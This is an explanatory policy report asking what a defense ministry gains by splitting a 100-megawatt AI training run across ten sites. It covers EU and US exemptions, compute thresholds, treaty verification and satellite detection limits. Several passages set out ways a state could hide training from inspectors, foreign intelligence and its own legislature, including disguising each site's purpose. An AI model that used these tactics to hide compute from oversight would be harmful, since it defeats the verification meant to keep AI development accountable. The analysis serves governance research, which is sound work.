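# What states gain from distributed AI training beyond their domestic exemptions

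## The four audiences and what counts as a gain

Distributed AI training means training one AI model on chips at several separate sites that exchange updates over a network. Large technology companies already do it, mainly because enough electricity for a whole training run is hard to find in one place, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). They also note that it creates a problem for governments, because plans for overseeing advanced AI tend to assume that training happens in a few big buildings that outsiders can find. Much of the writing on this problem is about developers who want to avoid regulation. But a country's AI rules often already exempt training for its military or intelligence services, so it is much less clear what a state would gain by distributing that training.

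A hypothetical defense ministry has the money and chips for a training program that draws 100 megawatts. It can run the program at one classified site or at ten sites of 10 megawatts each. The two options differ only in the number of sites. In both, the ministry owns the chips and buildings, the law exempts the work, and secrecy rules bind the staff.

At 100 megawatts, the ministry does not have to split the program for lack of electricity. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, ten times what the ministry needs (*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*). A ministry that splits a program this small probably has another reason. The size of the smaller sites also matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at roughly 10 megawatts,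 a figure taken from a single open-source analysis.

### What the ministry has to build

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it so that its outputs better fit the training data. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. Specialized chips do this arithmetic at different speeds, so analysts express their capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

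Those figures are enough to size the ministry's program. One of Epoch AI's records for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, pairs 288 megawatts of total facility power with 254,674 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, 100 megawatts supports about 88,000. If the chips run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and achieve 30% of their peak speed, the run comes to

88,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

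Epoch AI reaches a similar estimate starting from power. It calculates that 10 gigawatts would support a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about a hundred times the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A hundredth of that power would therefore support a run roughly the size of Grok 4's in the same time. Grok 4's was the largest known run when Epoch AI made the comparison, but the Abilene site alone has since passed a million H100-equivalents, more than eleven times what the ministry has. The imagined program is therefore serious but some way behind the commercial frontier.

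The chips sit in racks, along with network switches, power supplies and backup batteries. IFP, a think tank in Washington, compares 100 megawatts to the power needs of 75,000 homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a modern AI data center has cooling equipment around the building or on its roof. It usually also has a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. People have to pour the concrete, install the racks, replace the chips that fail and write the training code. At the rate in Epoch AI's cost model, about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the ministry would pay around $3 billion, some two thirds of it for computing hardware.

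### Spreading the run over several sites

The simplest way to spread a training run is to give every site a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each site works through a batch and calculates how its copy ought to change. The sites then exchange these changes, combine them, apply the same update to every copy and begin the next batch. They can also exchange updates less often, but this makes the model somewhat worse, by an amount that depends on the training algorithm.

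"Distributed training" covers physically very different arrangements. A few very large campuses linked by dedicated fiber are at one end of the range. Microsoft has linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, one of the company's managers describes them as a network of sites supporting a single job. Epoch AI's hypothetical design for a 10-gigawatt run has 23 sites of 300 to 800 megawatts each along 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Epoch AI estimates that the network would add less than 1% to construction costs and at most 5% to training time.

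The other extreme is many small sites that communicate over the ordinary internet. Startups have trained models this way with chips on different continents, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the biggest models of the day.

The ministry's ten sites fall between these. Each would have a thirtieth of the power of the smallest campus in Epoch AI's design but would hold thousands of chips, and a state can pay for private fiber where a volunteer network cannot. Evidence about giant campuses or hobbyists' machines therefore applies only partly to the ministry. The word "decentralized" can also mislead, because Epoch AI uses it for both ends of the range, while Kryś and colleagues reserve it for projects with no central coordinator. The ministry's program counts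 as distributed because the ministry remains in charge however many buildings it uses.

### Who might be watching

A state can want to hide a program from several bodies at once, and those bodies have very different powers.

| Audience | What it can observe | What it can compel | What it can do on finding the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature and courts | Budgets, official testimony, documents that the executive hands over | Testimony, records and obedience to the law, as far as exemptions and secrecy rules allow | Cut the money, change the law, order the ministry to stop |
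| The public, including journalists and researchers | Construction work, commercial satellite images, permits, company statements | Very little; people can request records, and the ministry can often refuse on security grounds | Publish, protest, vote, press legislators to act |
| Foreign intelligence services | Satellite images, signals, chip purchases, whatever their agents report | Nothing | Warn their own government, which can compete, bargain, impose sanctions, sabotage or attack |
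| Treaty inspectors | Declared sites, records of who holds which chips, suspect sites they have a right to enter | Access and records, on the treaty's terms | Report a violation to the member states, which choose the response |

Treaty inspectors are an audience that so far exists only in proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft provides for short-notice visits to suspected sites, called challenge inspections, and for the protection of whistleblowers. It also expects the United States and China to keep using their own intelligence services to check on each other, with or without a treaty.

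What a watcher can see depends partly on whose permission it needs. Satellite observation requires no one's permission. Flying aircraft or drones requires access to the airspace, which the ministry's government can deny, and obtaining electricity records requires the utility's cooperation, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. A legislative committee at home might get these records by written request, if the law allows it, but a foreign service would have to steal them.

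The audiences also inform one another, though not reliably. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that satellite images would help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites, so inspectors could visit a site that a foreign intelligence service had found. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START formalized part of this relationship. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), they let each party use "national technical means", its own satellites and similar tools for collecting information remotely, and barred it from interfering with the other's. But an intelligence service may also keep a discovery to itself to protect its sources, and a rival government can then know about a program that the ministry's own parliament has never heard of.

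### Four things to hide

The term "secret program" combines at least four separate secrets: that the program exists, where it is, what it is for, and how capable its models are. An audience can know any one of these without knowing the others.

A rival intelligence service could be fairly sure that the ministry had a program before it had any idea where to point a satellite, because chip purchases leave commercial records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, at a time when the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of the total. Epoch AI has since put its coverage of the world's AI computing capacity at 45%, with a margin of error from 30% to 78%. On those figures, it is still much easier to learn that somebody has bought a great many chips than to learn which buildings they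 went into.

The order tends to reverse for location and purpose. Of the 96 data centers in Epoch AI's database, 82 have a street address and 71 have a named user, and some of those names are labeled "speculative". These are mostly commercial sites whose owners have little reason to conceal them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also cautions that a machine's location does not establish who uses it, since customers can rent many of them remotely. People living beside the ministry's site could watch the cooling units arrive and still not know whether the chips inside were training a model for cyber operations, running a finished one, or processing the army's payroll.

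Capability is the hardest of the four to learn from outside, but analysts can estimate an upper limit from a site's size. They can estimate power from the cooling equipment, chips from the power, and the largest possible training run from the chips. Epoch AI reckons that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A foreign service that finds the ministry's single site has learned where the program is and roughly how big a model it could train. If the program is distributed instead, a service that finds one 10-megawatt site has found only a tenth of the program's capacity and may have no way of telling that the rest exists. Neither service would know how good the finished model was, because that also depends on data and the researchers' skill.

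Specialists in verification already treat some of these secrets as separate problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) separately covers how to locate AI chips, how to check that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and how to confirm that test results come from the model in question. These problems correspond closely to location, purpose and capability, and the paper proposes largely different methods for each.

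### The right comparison

The ministry's added gain is whatever it gets from dispersing the program that it wouldn't get from running the same program at one exempt, classified site. The usual comparison, with a regulated private company, gives a wrong answer.

A company can gain from splitting a training run because some rules apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of computing per training run or per cluster of chips. Kryś and colleagues describe how a malicious actor could avoid detection under such rules by dividing one run among several cloud providers, a practice they call compute structuring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the way money launderers break up payments to avoid bank reports. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also considers developers who would prefer not to be constrained by regulations. Such a developer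 escapes a legal duty by splitting the run. It also hides the run's full size from its cloud providers. As Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out, cloud companies know who is renting large amounts of computing from them, and splitting the work among several means each sees only part of it.

The ministry has no such duty to escape and no landlord. If it owes the domestic regulator no report on a run at one site, it owes none on a run at ten, and dispersal has gained it nothing in that respect. Set the dispersed ministry beside a regulated company at one site and the difference between them has three parts:

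total difference = effect of exemption + effect of classification + effect of dispersal.

Only the last term is added gain. A writer who credits the whole difference to distributed training is also counting what the ministry gains from its legal privileges.

The baseline also differs by audience. Domestic exemptions don't block foreign satellites, so against foreign intelligence the ministry starts with only the secrecy it can physically maintain at one 100-megawatt site, and dispersal could help somewhat. A domestic exemption would not release the state from a treaty either, but the single site might still start with some protection from inspectors. Scher and Thiergart expect physical inspection of highly sensitive government data centers to be politically difficult, so they advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities. A ministry that put one there anyway would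 make inspection harder even before it split training across sites.

Added gain can be negative, because it includes any losses from spreading out the run, such as a weaker model, more chips needed to train an equally good one, or new chances of discovery. Transformer argues that the fiber to join the sites would require large construction projects that are easy to track. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds that technicians have to visit every node to set it up and maintain it, and any of them might talk. The paper's example has tens of thousands of tiny nodes, so the argument is weaker for ten sites, but it still applies. Some gains don't depend on secrecy. Ten sites may survive an attack that would destroy one, and that counts as added gain even if every audience knows where all ten are.

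## What exemptions hide from legislatures, courts and the public

Two kinds of rule let the defense ministry keep its training program out of view at home. An exemption removes a duty, such as telling a regulator about a large training run. Classification forbids people to disclose information, whether or not a regulator has a right to it.

Exemption and secrecy don't always go together. The Trump administration's defense budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the rate used to price the ministry's program, that would pay for about fifteen programs of its size. The figure is public even though no regulator has to license the work. Legal duties can also apply to classified work. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*,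 an entry in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, Congress has required American intelligence agencies to apply their AI policies to publicly available models that they run in classified environments.

### The European Union's exclusion

The European Union's AI Act covers 27 countries, but Article 2(3) leaves out armies and intelligence services. It preserves member states' powers over national security, whoever does the work for them. It also excludes AI systems that organizations market, deploy or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the organization is a ministry or a private company.

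The European Commission's draft had a narrower exclusion, which covered only AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as the civil society group ECNL noted in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). Negotiators later added national security.

A lot depends on the word "exclusively", which the European Union explained in *Recital 24*, one of the introductory passages that guide courts in reading the Act. Suppose the ministry builds a system that finds weaknesses in enemy computer networks. The Act doesn't apply while only the military uses it. If the ministry lends it to the police for a month, the Act covers that use and the police have to make sure the system complies. If a company sells the same system to the army and to hospitals, the company has to comply, although the army remains free to use its copy for defense. If the army adapts a civilian product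 for the battlefield, that use stays outside the Act. The exclusion therefore depends on what people use a system for, not on how many computers trained it or where they were.

The "exclusively" clause covers AI systems, but the Act's duties for the largest training runs apply to general-purpose AI models, the trained networks on which developers build systems. The clause may therefore not cover a model that isn't part of a system. The ministry's lawyers could probably avoid arguing this point, because the other part of the paragraph protects national security powers in general. They could also cite the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, which places research and development outside the Act until a system or model reaches the market, since the ministry has no plans to market anything.

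Some lawyers think the exclusion is broader than EU law allows. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telecommunications companies that had to store their customers' data for security purposes, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state can't escape EU law simply by citing national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the judgment limits the national security exception to purely governmental activity. The Act extends the exception to private companies, so on this reading it contradicts case law that ranks above it. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, draw a more modest conclusion from the same judgment, that the EU treaties did not oblige legislators to exclude national security from the Act.

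The modest conclusion is safer because the Court was interpreting an existing telecommunications directive, and legislators who write a new law can normally decide how far it reaches. Even the bolder one would hardly affect the ministry, which owns its chips and buildings and employs its own staff. It would matter more if a contractor trained the model, or if the ministry had to rent some of its ten sites from cloud companies. Dispersal would then add private parties to the program and increase its legal risk.

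Other laws still apply. If the training data include personal information that internet companies originally collected, EU privacy law covers the processing, according to the Verfassungsblog article. Member states also have their own intelligence laws. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD works under a 2017 statute that requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithms. Constantino and van der Linden suggest that these duties may come close to what the AI Act would have required, but they doubt that every member state controls its agencies this well.

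### What binds American agencies in late 2026

American agencies have fewer rules to be exempt from, because Congress has passed no general law that makes AI developers register or license large training runs. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, the president only asked companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for government testing, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. Most of the AI rules that bind national security agencies come from the president, and some come from the annual defense act.

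The main presidential instruction is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, which replaced the Biden-era memorandum NSM-25. It says agencies must use AI that is reliable and controllable, test it, and obey privacy and civil liberties laws. President Trump gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex. The policy must include reporting requirements. He also ordered a plan for high-security computing facilities. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little guidance on how to protect the rights the memorandum mentions.

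The memorandum's last clause matters most for courts because it prevents anyone from acquiring a right to enforce the memorandum against the government. An agency that ignores the memorandum answers to the president, who can also rewrite it.

Some agencies can waive their own AI rules. The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive in September 2026, and the new version lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, even a ban on a particular use. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. The directive covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer can grant waivers without telling Congress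 or the public and without setting an end date.

Duties that Congress writes into law are harder to set aside. Section 1533 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to assess its major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* adds that the department's assessment framework must include standards for performance, testing and security. Section 1535 creates a committee on advanced AI, which must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). These duties apply to both classified and open work, but they are slow enough that the ministry's hypothetical 100-day run could begin and end between two reports.

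### Whether a state law can reach a federal program

The best-known American law on large training runs is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to any "person" who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the ministry's run would be about 4.5 times that size. The legislators did not define "person", so a lawyer could argue that a federal department counts as one. The argument would almost certainly fail, because the US Supreme Court has long held that states can't regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress clearly permits it. SB 53's heaviest duties also fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a test poorly suited to a government department. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful federal activity.

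Private contractors are less clearly exempt. If a large AI company trains a model in California for the Pentagon, SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. These duties apply unless they strictly conflict with the company's federal contract or federal law overrides them. The company may black out parts of what it publishes to protect national security, but it has to keep the full version for five years and, as far as security allows, explain what it removed.

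The public would see little of this because the California Legislature exempted the risk summaries and incident reports from the state's public records law. A federal program that used a contractor could still leave some record in Sacramento, while one run by the agency's own staff would not. Spreading the training across ten sites instead of one would not change this in either case.

### How agencies keep information from each audience

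When a legislature, a court or a citizen has a right to information about a program, American agencies rely on secrecy rules that differ for each audience.

Congress approves secret spending through classified annexes to its budget laws, which members read in secure rooms. The Defense Department can further limit who knows about its work by creating a special access program, which only people on an approved list may know about. Under section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code, the department must notify the defense committees before it starts such a program and report on it every year. For the most sensitive programs, the secretary can leave information out of the annual report but must then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. A separate law lets the president restrict notice of some covert actions to eight congressional leaders, but it concerns secret attempts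 to influence events abroad, so it would be a poor fit for training a model at home.

An American program like the ministry's could therefore be legal and cost $3 billion while only a handful of members of Congress knew about it. Those members could object to the funding, which would be about 0.2% of the $1.45 trillion that the administration requested for defense in fiscal year 2027.

In court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep out evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued after their husbands died in the crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret equipment, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Court ruled for the Air Force, holding that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally and that the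 judge must decide whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger to national security, if possible without reading the document. When the families obtained the report about half a century later, it described maintenance failures and, in their view, contained no military secrets.

If a case can't continue without the secret evidence, the judge may dismiss it. A lawsuit over a secret training program might not get that far, because plaintiffs in federal court must first show that the program harmed them, which is hard if the government won't admit the program exists.

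Members of the public can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold whatever officials have properly classified under an executive order. Agencies may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. A requester can sue, and the judge can inspect the documents privately, but judges usually defer to the agency on national security. Officials also don't always classify records carefully. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reported that the Air Force mentioned high error rates and frequent overclassification in an August 2026 notice.

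All these rules apply to one building just as they do to ten. An official can classify the location of a single site, and a judge can accept the privilege for it, whether or not the state has other sites.

China has much less need for military exemptions. Its main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, governs services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a military training run needs no special exemption. China's Data Security Law separately leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. China also has no legislature or courts independent enough of the Communist Party to force a defense program into the open. Almost all the audiences that might give a Chinese ministry reason to disperse its training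 are therefore abroad.

### Why splitting the run brings no further legal relief

Even if a court or legislature removed the ministry's exemptions, splitting the training run wouldn't help it avoid the main compute thresholds, because these count all the computing that goes into a model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to a recital in the Act, this total covers more than the initial training. SB 53 likewise counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning.

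President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had separate reporting thresholds for training runs and computing clusters. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required organizations that acquired large computing clusters to report them and their locations. The order's interim definition of a large cluster covered machines in a single data center, connected by fast networking, with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

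The ministry's 88,000 H100-equivalents have a combined peak speed of

88,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

The table applies each rule to a private company with the same hardware and the same training run of 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | All at one site | Each of ten sites | Does splitting avoid the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All training of the model | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
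| SB 53 | All training, including later fine-tuning | 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Executive Order 14110, training runs | All training of the model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Peak speed in one data center | 10²⁰ per second | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | Yes |

SB 53 counts the total operations used to train a model, so it doesn't matter that each site would do fewer than 10²⁶. In the EU, even a tenth of the run exceeds the threshold. Only the cluster rule would have treated the ten sites differently from a single site. A company that split its hardware this way would have kept the locations of its sites out of the government's files, but it would still have had to report the training run.

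California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters, among other things, to check their customers and be able to shut down a customer's training, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The reach of a similar future law would depend partly on how its drafters defined a cluster, so a company might gain by rearranging its chips, but a ministry exempt from the law would not.

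### What neighbors and local officials can still see

An exemption from AI rules does not exempt a data center from other rules, and people outside the ministry will notice some of the construction. Neighbors can photograph the building, even though classification may prevent officials from explaining what it is for.

Governments have legal ways to avoid local scrutiny. An American agency can build on a military base, where the public can't enter and local zoning boards have little power. But the Clean Air Act requires federal facilities to follow state and local air pollution rules as a private owner would, and a large set of diesel generators usually needs a permit. The president can exempt a facility from these rules if the country's "paramount interest" requires it.

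In the 1990s, former workers and workers' widows sued over hazardous waste that they alleged the Air Force had burned in open pits at its secret base near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51. In 1995 President Clinton exempted the base from waste laws that might have forced it to disclose classified information. The government also invoked the state secrets privilege, and a federal appeals court sided with it in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). The government kept the details secret, but Clinton's published order named Groom Lake. A program that needed the same protection at ten bases might need ten such exemptions, and each could identify another base to the public.

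Dispersal may well help the ministry avoid a public fight over one enormous building, but it also gives people more chances to notice some part of the program. Each of the ten smaller sites would use only as much power as about 7,500 homes. A site of that size is less likely to need a new power line or start an argument about electricity prices, and a journalist who finds one may think it too small to be interesting. However, ten sites have ten sets of neighbors, and the ministry may have to deal with several utilities and permit offices.

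A local newspaper that found the building would still need a source inside the program, or a legislature willing to ask, to learn what the army trains there.

### Hiding a program from the legislature unlawfully

So far the ministry has obeyed the law, and the few legislators entitled to know about the program do know. An executive might also conceal it from them, but no exemption from AI rules permits this. In the United States, other laws require the executive to inform the defense and intelligence committees, whether or not any AI rule applies.

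Executives have broken such duties before. Between 1984 and 1986, members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff secretly helped arm rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had cut off military aid. They raised money outside the federal budget, partly from secret arms sales to Iran, and lied to congressional committees about what they were doing. A Lebanese magazine revealed the Iranian sales in November 1986. The Iran-Contra affair depended on money and loyal staff, and needed no large buildings. The ministry's program is closer in physical scale to the Manhattan Project, which officials kept from most of Congress during the Second World War.

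An AI program on the ministry's scale would be harder to fund off the books than Iran-Contra, which involved tens of millions of dollars. Building ten sites instead of one would not reduce the $3 billion the ministry needs, and the duplicated equipment would probably increase it. The ministry could hide the spending by describing it falsely in the budget, but it could do that for a single site too.

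Dispersal might help a ministry lie about the program's purpose. If a legislative committee visited one building with 88,000 H100-equivalents, the ministry would struggle to present it as routine office computing. At a 10-megawatt site, the committee would see about 8,800, and the ministry could more plausibly claim that they analyze drone footage or run software that the army has bought. Legislators who know about several of the sites but believe each is a separate project could approve every part of the program without learning that it trains one large model. This deception would be harder with a single site, so dispersal gives the state some added advantage over its domestic overseers.

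How much a state gains by hiding AI training from its own overseers depends on how closely they look and whether the executive fears them. An executive that can openly refuse a legislature's demands has less reason to deceive it. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, written by defense policy advisers for War on the Rocks, says the Trump administration has rejected some limits that Congress placed on it and refused to follow some directions. It argues that Congress can't legally force a disobedient executive to comply and has to use its power over spending, its investigations or impeachment. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats were preparing to take control of both chambers and had promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Closer oversight could make concealment more tempting, but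 it would also make a false account of ten training sites harder to maintain.

A committee that suspected such a scheme could demand the department's total chip purchases and electricity use and compare them with what the known projects need, without having to find the sites itself. Officials might lie about those totals, but they would have to do so whether the training ran at one site or ten.

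## Three answers to whether dispersal adds anything

At home, dispersal makes it easier for the ministry to lie about what each site is for, but otherwise adds little. The ministry might gain more abroad, though people who study AI agreements and intelligence disagree about how much. None of them seems to have compared a dispersed state program with the same program at one exempt, classified site. They write about parts of the question, such as whether a scattered network would leak or whether inspectors would overlook small data centers. The three answers below combine these partial arguments, so a writer whose argument supports one answer might not accept all of it.

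### Dispersal adds little

The case against dispersal has four premises:

1. A state can guard a single site, or disguise its purpose, well enough to keep outsiders from learning what happens inside.
2. Splitting the program doesn't reduce the chips, money or electricity it needs, and it adds staff and equipment.
3. Every extra site and worker gives outsiders another way to find out.
4. A covert program would fall behind open ones, so hiding it better is worth little.

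*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes how a single site could be guarded. An American "Manhattan Project" for AI could use fortress-like data centers modeled on the sealed facilities where defense organizations handle highly classified material. Those facilities have thick concrete walls and armed guards, and few people can enter more than one working area. The project's servers would have no connection to the outside world. Ten sites that train one model can't match that isolation, even with private fiber between them, because they have to exchange updates.

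Walls and guards don't hide a building from satellites, but the ministry may not need to hide it if foreign analysts can't tell what the chips inside are doing.

Kryś and colleagues, who otherwise worry about distributed training, support the second premise. They point out that the new training methods change how developers can use computing power but don't imply that developers need less of it. The ministry has to obtain 88,000 H100-equivalents whether it uses one site or ten, and a foreign intelligence service that tracks chip purchases can notice them either way.

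MIRI makes the strongest argument about exposure. It considers someone who secretly trains a model on tens of thousands of small, unregistered nodes while its proposed treaty is in force. The treaty's members would begin by locating a very large share of existing AI chips, which would leave few for a secret network. They would also reward and protect researchers who reported violations. Inspectors who visited one node might find evidence leading to the rest. MIRI concludes that an evader is "highly unlikely" to keep such an operation secret. It doesn't say whether the evader is a government, although it mentions the difficulty of hiding every site from foreign intelligence agencies.

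*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses AI companies that might secretly use AI to speed up their own research. One common objection it lists is that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know.

If MIRI is right, a scattered program would probably fail to stay secret, but a single site might do no better. If ten sites had a 10% chance of staying hidden and one site had a 2% chance, for example, dispersal would still help. To conclude from MIRI's argument that dispersal adds little, one would also have to show that the ministry could protect a single site about as well.

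The claim that covert programs fall behind comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can inspect, and developers publish their research. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones, because the speed of AI progress depends heavily on computing power and the open projects would have far more. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario's text, reports the group's calculation that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the chips it had hidden.

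This reasoning applies to one hidden site as much as to ten. The scenario's worst case seems to be a covert Chinese program at a single location, according to an Algorism essay that its author drafted with AI systems. If secrecy brings a state so little, dispersal can't add much by improving secrecy. But the ministry might have a modest aim, such as a model that finds weaknesses in one enemy's networks, which it could achieve without overtaking anyone.

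### Dispersal defeats foreign observers

The argument that a state gains from dispersal rests on the limited number of analysts, satellites and agents available to the intelligence services watching it. If dispersal gives a service more places to check and makes each one look more ordinary, the service will probably miss part of the program or take longer to understand it.

Jason Ross Arnold develops the point about the number of places in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He criticizes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which the United States and China would threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance in AI. The threat works only if each country can tell how far the other has progressed, and Arnold doubts that it can. One of his reasons is that many organizations will probably develop advanced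 AI at once. A foreign intelligence service would have to track chips, algorithms, talent and energy across all of them, and some have many worksites. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, plus several in allied European countries.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI tools to help with verification once development becomes less centralized. Arnold replies that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

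Arnold's argument only partly fits the ministry. The laboratories he describes are mostly separate organizations, any of which might make a breakthrough. The ministry's ten sites train one model and share a budget and a network, so a spy in the right office could learn about all of them. Arnold also thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than Western ones because they have close ties to the government and the state can watch people more freely. A single Chinese site would have the same protection, so this difficulty comes from secrecy rather than dispersal.

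Arnold also doubts that chips and data centers reveal much about progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost far less to develop than leading American models. If a rival can watch a data center and still misjudge the model developed there, the ministry already hides much of its capability at a single site.

Partial information could also hurt the ministry. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Similarly, a rival that found three of the ministry's ten sites might guess that there were fifty and sabotage a program it would otherwise have tolerated.

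Scher and Thiergart assume that governments play a major role in AI development and that the cheaters are well-resourced states. If a treaty banned large training runs, they expect violations would be covert and perhaps highly distributed. Facilities with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small data centers. The ministry's sites, with about 8,800 H100-equivalents each, are similar in size. Small data centers are presumably far more common than large ones, and most have nothing to do with secret training, so observers would have many more buildings to rule out.

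Koopmanschap and Barten compare three tasks: keeping developers within a system of controls, stopping them from acquiring resources unchecked, and finding hidden capacity. They argue that finding hidden capacity would become unworkable first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Splitting the ministry's program makes each piece smaller but doesn't reduce the total computing it needs, so splitting helps the ministry if observers have to find every piece separately.

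Kryś and colleagues mainly have companies and online communities in mind. They expect governments to lose sight of some training because new algorithms let distant copies of a model exchange updates much less often, in many cases 500 times less. Developers could then use slower connections and rely less on the large, tightly connected clusters that are easy to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* goes further and warns that, if distributed training continues to scale, outsiders could be unable to detect the largest training runs by physical means within a decade.

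The ministry might benefit from the same methods, but it already has a secrecy law and guards that a private developer lacks. A company could gain a great deal from concealment while a state gained only a little, because the state's work was already harder to observe.

### The gain depends on the treaty and the risk of attack

Whether dispersal adds anything could also depend on the rules. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, explains that limits on training fail if a developer can train a dangerous model across several clusters that are each small enough to be legal.

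Suppose a treaty monitored only sites above 20 megawatts. The ministry's single site would be inspected, but none of its ten smaller sites would. MIRI's draft treaty has a much lower limit and requires countries to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. Each of the ministry's ten sites is about 550 times that size, so the ministry would have to register or hide all ten. It would need about 5,500 sites to keep each one under the limit. Even then it would break the treaty, because the draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster.

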